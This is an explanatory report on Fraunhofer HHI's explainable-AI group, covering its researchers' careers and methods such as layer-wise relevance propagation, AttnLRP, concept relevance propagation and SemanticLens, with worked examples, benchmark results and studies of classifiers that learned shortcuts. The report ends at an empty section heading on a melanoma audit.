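# Key researchers of the Fraunhofer HHI explainable AI group: their work and later careers

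## The seven researchers and the posts they have held

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show why an AI model produced a given output or what the model has learned. Part of the field developed at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, a telecommunications institute within Fraunhofer, Germany's organisation for applied research. Besides AI, HHI works on video, photonics and wireless communication. Its explainable AI group became known for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method that traces a model's output back to its inputs.

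Seven people did much of the work on LRP and the methods that grew out of it. Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin run the group, and Leila Arras, Reduan Achtibat and Maximilian Dreyer joined it as younger researchers. Grégoire Montavon and Alexander Binder were at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), not HHI, when they helped invent LRP, and both have since become professors elsewhere.

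### Neurons, attributions and heatmaps

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. In an image classifier, the first layer holds the pixels and the last holds a score for a label such as "cat". During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the scores fit.

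Each of these steps is simple, but there are far too many of them to follow. Plattform Lernende Systeme, Germany's national AI platform, introduces an interview with Samek by noting that large language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons and billions of adjustable parameters, and that the function of any single neuron remains largely unclear. This is why people often complain that such a model is a black box.

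In 2015, Bach, Binder and colleagues addressed this complaint for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to give every pixel a number, positive if the pixel was evidence for a label such as "cat" and negative if it was evidence against, with the numbers adding up to roughly the classifier's score. A set of such numbers is called an attribution, and a heatmap displays them as colours laid over the picture. Fraunhofer HHI's page *Wojciech Samek* includes an example in which a network has labelled a photograph "rooster", and the heatmap highlights the bird's red comb and wattle as the basis for that decision.

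Binder (2021) warned in *Aspects of explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides for students in Oslo, that the pixels to which a network's score is most sensitive need not be the pixels that contributed most to it. The gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, so it can differ from an attribution, which measures contribution. Suppose a score is five times one input plus a second input. If the first input is zero and the second is ten, the whole score of ten comes from the second input, yet the gradient is five times larger for the first.

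Attribution is only one way to explain a model. The same lecture covered methods that look for similar examples, find similar inputs with a different prediction, or collect the images that most strongly activate one part of the network. The last approach describes the model in general, while an attribution describes a single decision. Achtibat and Dreyer later worked on combining the two.

LRP passes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, giving larger shares to neurons that contributed more to it. At the input layer, each pixel or word receives a share, called its relevance, and a heatmap displays these shares.

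In *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a 2025 retrospective, Fraunhofer HHI calls LRP the first general method for systematically explaining the decisions of neural networks. The institute is judging its own work, and the claim depends largely on the word "general", because researchers had used gradients as explanations before 2015. The retrospective is more useful for its chronology, which divides the Berlin work into three periods: explaining individual predictions (2012 to 2018), studying the concepts inside a model (2018 to 2023), and the current attempt to describe every component of a model systematically. Samek, Lapuschkin, Montavon and Binder did their best-known joint work in the first period. Achtibat and Dreyer joined during the second.

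### Who wrote the 2015 paper, and from where

The journal *PLOS ONE* received the LRP paper in May 2014 and published it on 10 July 2015. Later descriptions of "the HHI group" tend to be unclear about who worked at HHI, but the paper lists its six authors' affiliations. Only Sebastian Bach, who now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin, and Samek gave HHI as an address, and both also gave TU Berlin. Montavon gave TU Berlin alone, and the funding statement describes him as an employee of its Machine Learning Group. Binder gave TU Berlin and the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). Frederick Klauschen was at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital.

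The sixth author, Klaus-Robert Müller, listed TU Berlin and Korea University as his affiliations. He heads the Machine Learning Group at TU Berlin and co-directs the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), an AI centre whose partners include TU Berlin and the Charité. Fraunhofer HHI names him and Samek as the leaders of the team that developed LRP.

So Montavon and Binder were outside collaborators when the method appeared. Nothing in their later careers suggests that they ever worked at HHI, since their posts have been at universities, the Charité and BIFOLD. Neither was a minor contributor, though. Binder, who did not work at HHI, shared the lead authorship equally with Bach. Five of the six authors had a TU Berlin address, so LRP is at least as much a TU Berlin method as a Fraunhofer one.

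The patents mentioned in the paper hint that the TU Berlin and Charité authors began with older image classifiers and that the method then spread to neural networks. Binder, Klauschen and Müller already had an application pending for a way to show which pixels mattered to a "bag of words" classifier, an older kind of image recognition that summarises a picture by its small local features. That application did not cover neural networks, but a second one followed on relevance scores for them. The paper covers both kinds of classifier, which fits this order.

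### Samek and Lapuschkin at HHI

Samek studied computer science at Humboldt University of Berlin from 2004 to 2010, according to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*. He also studied at Heriot-Watt University and the University of Edinburgh, and was a visiting researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. TU Berlin awarded him his doctorate in 2014. That year he began building up HHI's machine learning group, which he and Bach listed as their affiliation on the LRP paper.

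The group became a department of its own in 2021, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek appointed Professor of Machine Learning and Communication at TU Berlin* (2022), a notice of 4 May 2022 that dates the change to "last year". BIFOLD announced in an undated notice that HHI had set up a department for artificial intelligence under Samek, until then leader of the machine learning group, partly to move research on explainability and neural network compression into industry.

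TU Berlin appointed Samek professor with effect from 1 May 2022, and he stayed on at HHI. His university group is called Machine Learning and Communication, and explainability is only part of his work. By the time of his appointment, his team had 12 patent registrations and had helped to develop an international MPEG standard for compressing neural networks. He said then that he wanted to move beyond "purely 'explaining'" and eventually build procedures that use explanations to audit models. As of May 2026 he still held all three affiliations; *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) lists him at HHI, TU Berlin and BIFOLD.

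Lapuschkin's record is harder to follow because he has published under two surnames. Fraunhofer HHI's list of his publications uses Bach for papers up to 2015, a mix of the two names in 2016, and Lapuschkin from 2017 on. Binder (2019) confirms on a title slide of *Explaining deep learning for identifying structures and biases in computer vision* that both names belong to one person. A search for only "Bach" will find the LRP paper but miss the 2019 study, with Lapuschkin as first author, that used LRP to find image classifiers that gave right answers for the wrong reasons, while a search for only "Lapuschkin" will find that study but miss the LRP paper.

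Lapuschkin holds a doctorate in natural sciences. In March 2026, Fraunhofer HHI's team page listed him and Samek as heads of the Explainable Artificial Intelligence Group. Samek also heads the department that the group belongs to. The May 2026 paper by Labarta and colleagues gives HHI as Lapuschkin's only affiliation. It lists three institutions for Samek, so it would probably also have listed a second current post for Lapuschkin if he had one.

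### Montavon and Binder outside HHI

Montavon earned a master's degree in communication systems at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne and, in 2013, a doctorate in machine learning at TU Berlin. He was the first author of a 2017 article on deep Taylor decomposition, which gives LRP a mathematical foundation by approximating the network one neuron at a time. Lapuschkin, Binder, Samek and Müller wrote it with him, and the journal *Pattern Recognition* gave it a best paper award.

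From 2022 to 2025 Montavon was a guest professor at Freie Universität Berlin, and he also led a research group at BIFOLD. The university's page *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon* lists him as a former member and gives the Charité and BIFOLD as his later affiliations.

Montavon's present post began on 1 April 2025. It is one of several professorships that BIFOLD planned at the Charité. His group there works on explainable machine learning in medicine and belongs to the hospital's German Heart Center. BIFOLD announced at the time that the group would continue its "long-standing collaboration" with the Machine Learning group at TU Berlin and with HHI. This is consistent with the 2015 affiliations, since HHI is a partner of Montavon's and not a former employer.

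Binder studied mathematics at Humboldt University and received his doctorate in computer science from TU Berlin in 2013 under Müller. His thesis was on recognising visual concepts in images with bag-of-words methods. He then spent most of a decade in Singapore, as an assistant professor at SUTD from 2015 to 2020 and later as an associate professor at the Singapore Institute of Technology. He has said that he wrote many of his fundamental papers on LRP while at SUTD.

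In between, Binder held a post in Oslo, but the universities that have employed him since then disagree about when. ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig (2025), in *Explaining the Black Box*, lists Oslo before SUTD, which would put it between his doctorate in 2013 and his start in Singapore in 2015. University of Magdeburg's *Spotlight on Professors*, from May 2024, places him in Oslo for about a year between the two Singapore posts. His vita at OvGU Magdeburg (the same university) gives more exact dates, listing him as an associate professor in Oslo in 2021 and then at the Singapore Institute of Technology from December 2021 to March 2024.

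The Magdeburg version is almost certainly right. Binder's lecture slides carry the University of Oslo's name and the date 24 April 2021. The LRP paper, submitted in May 2014 and published in July 2015, lists him at TU Berlin and SUTD and does not mention Oslo. An earlier stay in Norway is possible, but only the Leipzig account suggests one, and it omits the well-documented stay of 2021. Most likely, somebody in Leipzig put the posts in the wrong order.

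Binder became professor of computer vision at Magdeburg in April 2024. On 28 October 2025, *Explaining the Black Box* introduced him as Leipzig University's new professor for multimodal machine learning, the study of models that combine text, images, sound and other kinds of data. He is also a principal investigator at ScaDS.AI, a centre for data science and AI that spans Dresden and Leipzig.

Binder and Montavon continued to work with Lapuschkin after their moves. Fraunhofer HHI's list of Lapuschkin's publications includes papers with Binder and a paper with Montavon as late as 2023.

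### Arras, Achtibat and Dreyer

The March 2026 team page lists 26 people below the two heads, including Arras, Achtibat and Dreyer but not Montavon or Binder. Arras, Achtibat and Dreyer appear without a doctoral title. This is only weak evidence about their degrees, because such pages are often out of date, but the page does not omit all titles, since one colleague on the same list is given as "Dr."

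Arras has published with Samek since 2016. She holds a master's degree in computer science from TU Berlin. As of November 2026, BIFOLD's *Leila Arras* describes her as a doctoral researcher and research associate at HHI and a member of the BIFOLD Graduate School. This is the most recent information on any of the three. She extended LRP to recurrent neural networks, which read text one word at a time, and devised measurements for comparing explanation methods. Her recent work is on large language models.

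Less is documented about Achtibat's career. The team page shows that he was at HHI in March 2026 and lists him without a doctoral title, which suggests but does not prove that he had not completed a doctorate by then. He was the first author of the 2023 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP to the concepts inside a network. In 2024 he led the work on AttnLRP, a version of LRP for the transformer networks used in current language models.

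Dreyer was the second author of the CRP article and the lead author of SemanticLens, a 2025 method for labelling and searching a model's neurons. His dissertation, published at TU Berlin in 2026, combines several years of this work into one framework for explaining a vision model component by component, summarising the findings over whole datasets, and using them to correct the model's faults. German universities normally publish a thesis only after the candidate has defended it, so Dreyer had very likely passed his examination by the time it appeared, whatever the team page showed in March. He did not leave HHI straight away. *From Attribution to Action*, by Labarta and colleagues, still lists the institute as his only affiliation in the version dated 26 May 2026.

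## How relevance is traced through image, text and language models

### The basic rule

In 2015 Bach and colleagues set out exactly how LRP divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs. When the network runs forwards, each input to a neuron adds its activation times its weight to the neuron's output. On the way back, it receives the same proportion of the neuron's relevance:

relevance of input = (activation × weight) ÷ (output of neuron + ε) × relevance of neuron

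Here ε (epsilon) is a small number with the same sign as the output, which keeps the denominator away from zero. An input that feeds several neurons receives a share of relevance from each, and its total relevance is the sum of those shares.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs with activations 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1. Its output is 3 − 2 = 1. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the neuron, the first input receives 3 and the second receives −2, which sum to 1. The second input's share is negative because it lowered the output. With an ε of 0.25, the denominator grows to 1.25 and the inputs receive 2.4 and −1.6. These sum to 0.8, so ε has absorbed 0.2. In practice, ε is much smaller and absorbs very little relevance.

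Conservation requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer. This makes a pixel's relevance a portion of the score rather than a number on an arbitrary scale. Most networks satisfy conservation only approximately, because neurons usually add a constant, called a bias, which receives part of the relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that the inputs' relevances add up exactly to the score only if all biases are zero, which gives programmers a useful check on their code. Conservation doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, since a method that assigned the whole score to the top left pixel would also satisfy it.

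The example also shows how the basic rule can fail. If the second weight is −1.49 instead of −1, the output falls to 0.02, and the inputs would receive 150 and −149 if the neuron still received a relevance of 1. Normally this doesn't happen, because a neuron with a tiny output contributes little to the next layer and so receives little relevance. It does happen when a different rule elsewhere in the network gives such a neuron a large share. Even without such extreme values, large shares of opposite sign can make the heatmaps of deep image networks very noisy.

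Later rules therefore favour positive contributions. The gamma rule, which Montavon and colleagues described in a 2019 overview of LRP, gives them extra weight in both the numerator and the denominator. With a gamma of 1, the inputs in the original example receive 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 3 and −2. As gamma grows, the shares approach 1 and 0, so the heatmap becomes cleaner but loses the evidence against the label.

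### Products of two signals

The basic rule assumes fixed weights. This assumption fails in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks that keep a running memory of the text. An LSTM multiplies signals by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each signal gets through, and it computes both the gates and the signals from the text.

A gate of 0.5 multiplied by a signal of 4 gives an output of 2, and this example assumes that the output's relevance is also 2. If the gate counts as the weight, the signal contributed the entire output and receives a relevance of 2. But the signal could equally count as the weight, and the gate would then receive 2. Applying the rule to both factors turns a relevance of 2 into 4, which breaks conservation.

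In a 2017 paper on sentiment analysis, Arras, Montavon, Müller and Samek proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that the signal carries the information and the gate only regulates it. Arras and others developed this rule further in a 2019 book chapter on LSTMs. In the example, the signal receives 2 and the gate 0, which restores conservation. But the rule ignores whatever set the gate, so a word such as "not" that affected the output only by closing a gate would receive no relevance by that route.

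### Tests with a known answer

A heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong, and nobody knows what the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph would be. In 2022 Arras, Ahmed Osman and Samek published CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark that avoids this problem by using computer-generated scenes of simple objects and questions about them. Because software generates both, its designers can work out which objects matter for the answer. For a question about the colour of a small sphere, the relevance should fall on that sphere.

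One of the benchmark's measures is relevance mass accuracy, the fraction of all positive relevance that lands inside the correct region. Arras and colleagues later cited the benchmark as evidence that a method's settings can greatly affect the quality of its explanations. Their example was integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input. Researchers often use zeros as the baseline, which may not be the best choice.

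Such tests rely on the model using the objects it should use. If a model reaches the right answer by a shortcut, an accurate heatmap of the shortcut will get a bad score. Researchers therefore also use perturbation tests, which remove the supposedly important inputs and check whether the model's output changes. These tests don't require a correct answer, but they give the model damaged inputs unlike anything in its training data.

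### AttnLRP and the transformer

Transformers multiply signals in every layer. They split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. An attention head compares one token's query with the keys of the others to get a score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Each layer has many heads in parallel.

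Researchers had applied LRP to transformers before. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to measure how much individual heads mattered, but did not trace relevance back to the input words. *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which Montavon co-wrote, treated the attention weights as constants. This amounts to Arras's rule for gates, since the values receive all the relevance and the queries and keys, which determine how much attention each token gets, receive none.

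Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues dropped that simplification in *AttnLRP* (2024). They used Montavon's deep Taylor decomposition to derive a separate rule for each operation that the basic rule could not handle.

AttnLRP divides the relevance of an attention output among the weight-value products that sum to it, then splits each product's share equally between the weight and the value. For example, if a head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to values of 4 and 8, the products are 3 and 2, and the output is 5. If the relevance is also 5, the first weight and its value receive 1.5 each, and the second weight and its value receive 1 each, so the total is still 5. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so both receive equal credit. This argument uses zero as the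 baseline, which is a less obvious choice for an attention weight than for a value. Arras's 2019 chapter had already used a similar split for some modified LSTMs.

The softmax rule is more complicated. It takes the relevance of an input's own output, subtracts the input's softmax weight times the total relevance of all outputs, and multiplies the result by the input. With inputs of 2 and 0, the softmax weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second receives 0. The other 0.76 isn't passed to the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. Awkwardly, adding 1 to both inputs leaves the softmax weights unchanged but changes the inputs'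 relevances to about 0.36 and −0.12.

Normalisation layers rescale a token's numbers to a standard size. AttnLRP passes relevance through this rescaling step unchanged, as *XAI for Transformers* in effect did, and applies the basic rule to any linear steps around it. With a straightforward linear approximation, a constant term would absorb over 99% of the relevance.

Near-zero outputs also cause problems at the softmax. Some earlier versions of LRP enforced strict conservation there, which can send relevance to inputs that are close to zero. Achtibat and colleagues tested two such rules on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with a question about how high an expedition climbed on Everest in 1922. The relevances reached magnitudes of around 10<sup>15</sup>, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4, and the correct number in the text received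 the most relevance.

### Cost and results in 2024

AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, however long the text is, while methods that remove one token at a time need a forward pass for every token. But AttnLRP uses more memory. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, its developers could run the token-removal methods on a 70-billion-parameter model with a text of 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP ran out of memory.

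To measure faithfulness, they replaced the inputs with zeros, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. If the relevances are right, the model's score should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves. For question answering, they instead counted how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer. The table shows both measures, and higher is better for each. CP-LRP is their name for the method from *XAI for Transformers*.

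| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet (area) | Llama 2 7B, film reviews (area) | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia (area) | Mixtral 8x7B, questions (hit rate) | Flan-T5-XL, questions (hit rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
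| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not run | not run | not run | not run |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the best or joint-best score in every column of the table and was the state of the art in 2024. But the new attention rules mattered less for images than the table suggests, because AttnLRP used the gamma rule on the vision transformer and the CP-LRP in the table did not. When Achtibat and colleagues added the gamma rule to CP-LRP, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, almost level with AttnLRP.

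The new rules substantially improved the results for language models, and not only in the attention layers. Mixtral sends each token through a few of several specialised subnetworks, which it chooses with a softmax. Replacing CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's raised the hit rate from 0.50 to 0.70. Extending the new rules to other multiplications raised it to 0.78, and extending them to the softmax that chooses the subnetworks raised it to 0.96.

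Because AttnLRP assigns relevance to every neuron, it can also be used to find neurons to change. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, the prompt "Ice bears live in the" and found a neuron associated with cold that contributed strongly to the answer "Arctic". When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. A few chosen prompts can't establish how reliably this works.

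### Where AttnLRP falls behind

The most informative later test of AttnLRP came from the same institute. Arras and colleagues used grammar to extend testing against a known correct answer to language. In English, a verb agrees with its subject, so a model that chooses between "is" and "are" should rely on the subject. They collected 29,000 natural examples and explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms.

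On Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, AttnLRP placed the subject among the two most relevant tokens 88% of the time. The rate was 69% for both the older LRP rules and ALTI-Logit, another method, which doesn't trace contributions back through the feed-forward parts of a transformer. On the small version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, ALTI-Logit did best at 87%, followed by the older LRP rules at 74% and AttnLRP at 71%. The ranking was the same on the larger GPT-2. On the basic version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, the plain gradient tied with AttnLRP.

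Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differed so much between model families that share most of their components. Until someone can, a good result on one family is weak evidence that AttnLRP will work on another, so it makes sense to test the method on a new model before relying on it. The researchers also found a simpler way to program AttnLRP that ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

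### From explaining language models to steering them

Most of the group's newer work on language models uses AttnLRP to find which parts of a model are responsible for a behaviour. The studies from 2025 and 2026 use open models with at most nine billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading systems.

A language model can answer a question from a document in the prompt or from what it learned in training. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads used for each. They asked models questions with documents whose facts had been altered, so that the expected answer could only come from the document, and also asked questions without any document. For each head, they subtracted its average relevance without a document from its average relevance with one. They called the 100 heads with the highest differences "in-context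 heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads".

They then switched these heads off. In Llama 3.1, switching off 20 of them cut the proportion of correct answer content by 14% to 64%, depending on the setting, while switching off random heads had hardly any effect. Switching off 20 in-context heads reduced performance about as much as switching off 100 heads chosen by their attention weights alone. Heads identified on one set of questions also mattered on another. This is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap because it shows what happens when the model is changed.

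In *Attribution-Guided Decoding*, Komorowski, Golimblevskaia and colleagues (2025) use AttnLRP to guide a language model's word choice as it generates text. At each step, they take up to five likely next tokens, compute how much each depends on the user's instruction, and choose the one that depends on it most. In their example, the instruction is to use the word "royal" in a description of Edinburgh. The model's most likely next word is "festival", but the method chooses "royal" because it depends more on the instruction.

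With this method, the share of Llama 3.1's responses that met every constraint rose from 66.0% to 79.1%, but a separate text-quality score fell from 81.3% to 73.2%. The product of the two scores rose from 53.7% with ordinary decoding to 57.9%. The much cruder input × gradient method also reached 57.9%, with fewer constraints met but better text. On Google's Gemma 3, the product fell from 69.7% to 67.4%. A version that steps in only when the model is uncertain raised it to 70.6%, but input × gradient did better in that setting, at 72.5%. AttnLRP is the better choice for someone who cares mainly about following instructions, but these figures show no clear advantage for it in overall usefulness.

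Speed is a more convincing benefit. Function vectors are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads, and adding them to a model can make it perform a task, such as translation, without instructions to do so. The standard way to select the heads is to alter them one by one and measure the effect. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Achtibat, Lapuschkin and Samek, used AttnLRP instead, which was 337 to 803 times faster, depending on the model.

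AttnLRP was also more accurate than the standard method, by up to 19 percentage points, when the researchers chose a single set of 20 heads for all tasks. When they chose heads separately for each task, the two methods did about equally well. Unlike the standard method, AttnLRP required the researchers to mark by hand the words in each instruction that define the task, such as "country" in a request to name a capital's country.

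### Assessments from outside the group

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), working outside the group, argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions of LRP for transformers violate conservation because they entirely ignore positional encoding, the extra information a transformer needs about the order of its tokens. Their criticism carries some weight because one of them, Lior Wolf, had co-written *XAI for Transformers*. Another outside paper, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), compares LRP with the effect of removing one input at a time.

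Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, used LRP rules, including AttnLRP's equal split, to shortlist neurons for steering a model. Several of them work at TU Berlin and BIFOLD, so they are not fully independent. On an English-to-French translation task, some of the neurons they examined from the 16 with the highest predicted benefit lowered the score of the correct answer. The predictions assume that the effect of a change grows in proportion to its size and that neurons act separately, but neither assumption held. The problem therefore affects any method that makes these assumptions, not only AttnLRP. Ernst and colleagues dealt with it by recalculating the predictions after each adjustment.

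Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) at Stanford reported the clearest defeat for AttnLRP in *Matryoshka Attribution*. They tested it on a public benchmark for finding the internal components that a model needs for a task. The benchmark keeps only a method's top-ranked components unchanged, replaces the activity of the rest with activity from a different input, and measures how much of the model's behaviour survives. Their own method beat AttnLRP and every other method they tested by a statistically significant margin across 12 combinations of model and task. It has an advantage because it learns its ranking by training on almost exactly what the benchmark measures, and it needs new training for each task. AttnLRP needs no training and can explain a single answer, but it is no longer the best tool available for finding which components matter for a whole task.

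## Finding and correcting wrong reasons inside a model

### The horse pictures

The best-known discovery made with LRP is that a classifier recognised horses by a line of text. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises a picture using statistics about small patches of it. Both had excellent test scores, including on horses.

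The heatmaps showed that the neural network relied on the horse and its rider, while the older Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, a line of text crediting the photograph's origin. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, and in their main example it no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classification changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

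When a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason, researchers call it a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around it. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in medical imaging and in language models. Montavon has studied them in models trained without labels.

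In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *Explainable AI*, Samek uses the horse case to answer the common objection that good test results may be enough for AI, since people take medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. He replied that models with good results can turn out to be cheating. The case supports him, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags. But his short version can sound like a finding about neural networks, because it leaves out that the neural network didn't rely on the tag.

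### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Neural networks have shortcuts of their own, but finding them by looking at one heatmap at a time is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few from each. It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class, such as all the horses.
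2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small, uniform size, which makes them easier to compare.
3. Group them by spectral clustering. This method links each heatmap to similar ones and then divides the resulting web where the links are weakest.
4. Use the eigenvalues, a series of numbers calculated from the links, to judge how distinct the groups are. With four well-separated groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. A large jump of this kind is a reason to look closer.

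SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the other two. The tag probably formed two groups because one contained upright pictures and the other wide ones, so the tag was in a different place in each.

SpRAy also revealed that the neural network was using a shortcut. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software fills in the edges of any other shape. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, which is good evidence that the sorting is useful.

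### What a heatmap leaves out

SpRAy compares where relevance falls but doesn't identify which features the network used there. If a heatmap highlights a zebra's flank, the network may have responded to the stripes, the fur or the outline of the body. Samek made this point when Fraunhofer HHI (2023) announced CRP, a method that Achtibat, Dreyer and others developed to identify those features.

LRP assigns relevance to every neuron on the way back to the pixels, and CRP uses these values. It first picks a neuron with high relevance for the decision. It then sets the relevance of all other neurons in that layer to zero and continues the backward pass, which produces a heatmap for that neuron alone. Finally, it searches a dataset for the images in which the neuron had the most relevance. If they all show stripes, the neuron probably responds to stripes.

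Suppose a layer has two neurons, with relevances of 3 and 1. CRP computes the first neuron's heatmap by sending back only the 3, and the second's by sending back only the 1. The two heatmaps add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap, because the proportions in which LRP divides relevance don't depend on how much relevance arrives. CRP therefore splits the LRP explanation into parts, and any error in the LRP rules carries over to those parts.

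Searching by relevance also differs from the older approach of finding the images that activate a neuron most strongly. A neuron can be very active on an image but have little influence on the model's answer if the next layer gives it little weight.

In his 2025 lecture slides, *Inspecting AI Like Engineers*, Samek gives the example of a network that labelled a picture "swimming trunks". The relevant concepts were skin, body, hair and water, so the network had relied on the bather and the pool. Fraunhofer HHI reports that researchers also used CRP to display the concepts behind a model that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, so that they could compare those concepts with the brain regions known to be affected.

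### Prototypes

CRP still explains one decision at a time. Dreyer's prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) summarise a whole dataset, as SpRAy does, but group decisions by the concepts involved rather than by the position of the relevant pixels.

In Fraunhofer HHI's *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations* (PCX), CRP first gives every training image a list of relevance scores, one per concept. PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the lists for each class, describing them as a few overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud is a prototype, which for the class "dog" might correspond to one breed. The training image closest to the cloud's centre illustrates the prototype.

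Researchers can then compare a new decision with the prototypes. If its concepts are unusual for the class, it gets a low likelihood, and the comparison shows which concepts are missing or unusually strong. This only checks whether a decision is typical, not whether it is right. If a fifth of the horse images in the training data have a source tag, relying on the tag is typical, and a person still has to look at the prototype and recognize that the tag is a wrong reason.

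### How SemanticLens describes a neuron

With CRP and PCX, a person has to look at example images and decide what a neuron responds to. That is impractical for a network with thousands of neurons. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) used a second AI model to do this instead.

The second model is usually a version of CLIP, which OpenAI originally developed. CLIP turns both pictures and text into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" get similar vectors. SemanticLens collects the images that activate a neuron most strongly, 30 of them in the main experiments, and uses CRP to crop away the irrelevant parts. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron. CRP separately measures how much the neuron matters for each decision.

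A user can then search the network's neurons with a word or a picture. SemanticLens scores each neuron like this:

score = similarity(query, neuron) − similarity(empty query, neuron)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Subtracting the score for an empty query removes the similarity a neuron would have to any text. When Dreyer and colleagues searched ResNet50v2, a standard image classifier, for "person", the two best matches were a neuron for hijabs and one for dark skin. The dark-skin neuron also contributed to the label "steel drum", a possible fairness problem that accuracy tests would not have revealed.

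Labelling uses the same search with a fixed list of words. Each neuron gets the best-matching word, or no label if no word matches better than the empty query. Over a hundred neurons matched "dog", but none matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, which suggests a gap in what the network had learned.

To audit a model, the user writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious ones. For "ox", the valid list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list included palm trees, carts and "Indian person", because many of the training photographs showed farmers at work. SemanticLens finds the best match for each neuron on both lists and shows how much the neuron matters. Important neurons matched all three of those spurious concepts.

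Dreyer and colleagues then tested whether this affected the network's answers. They generated pictures that contained the spurious concepts but no ox, and measured how often a real ox picture got a higher "ox" score than a generated one. When the generated pictures contained one spurious concept at a time, the real ox scored higher in more than 98% of comparisons. When they showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, that share fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of these pictures. The researchers also audited 26 other classes and found relevant neurons outside the valid list in every one, such as neurons for snow in "shovel" and for a child in "screwdriver".

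### The melanoma audit

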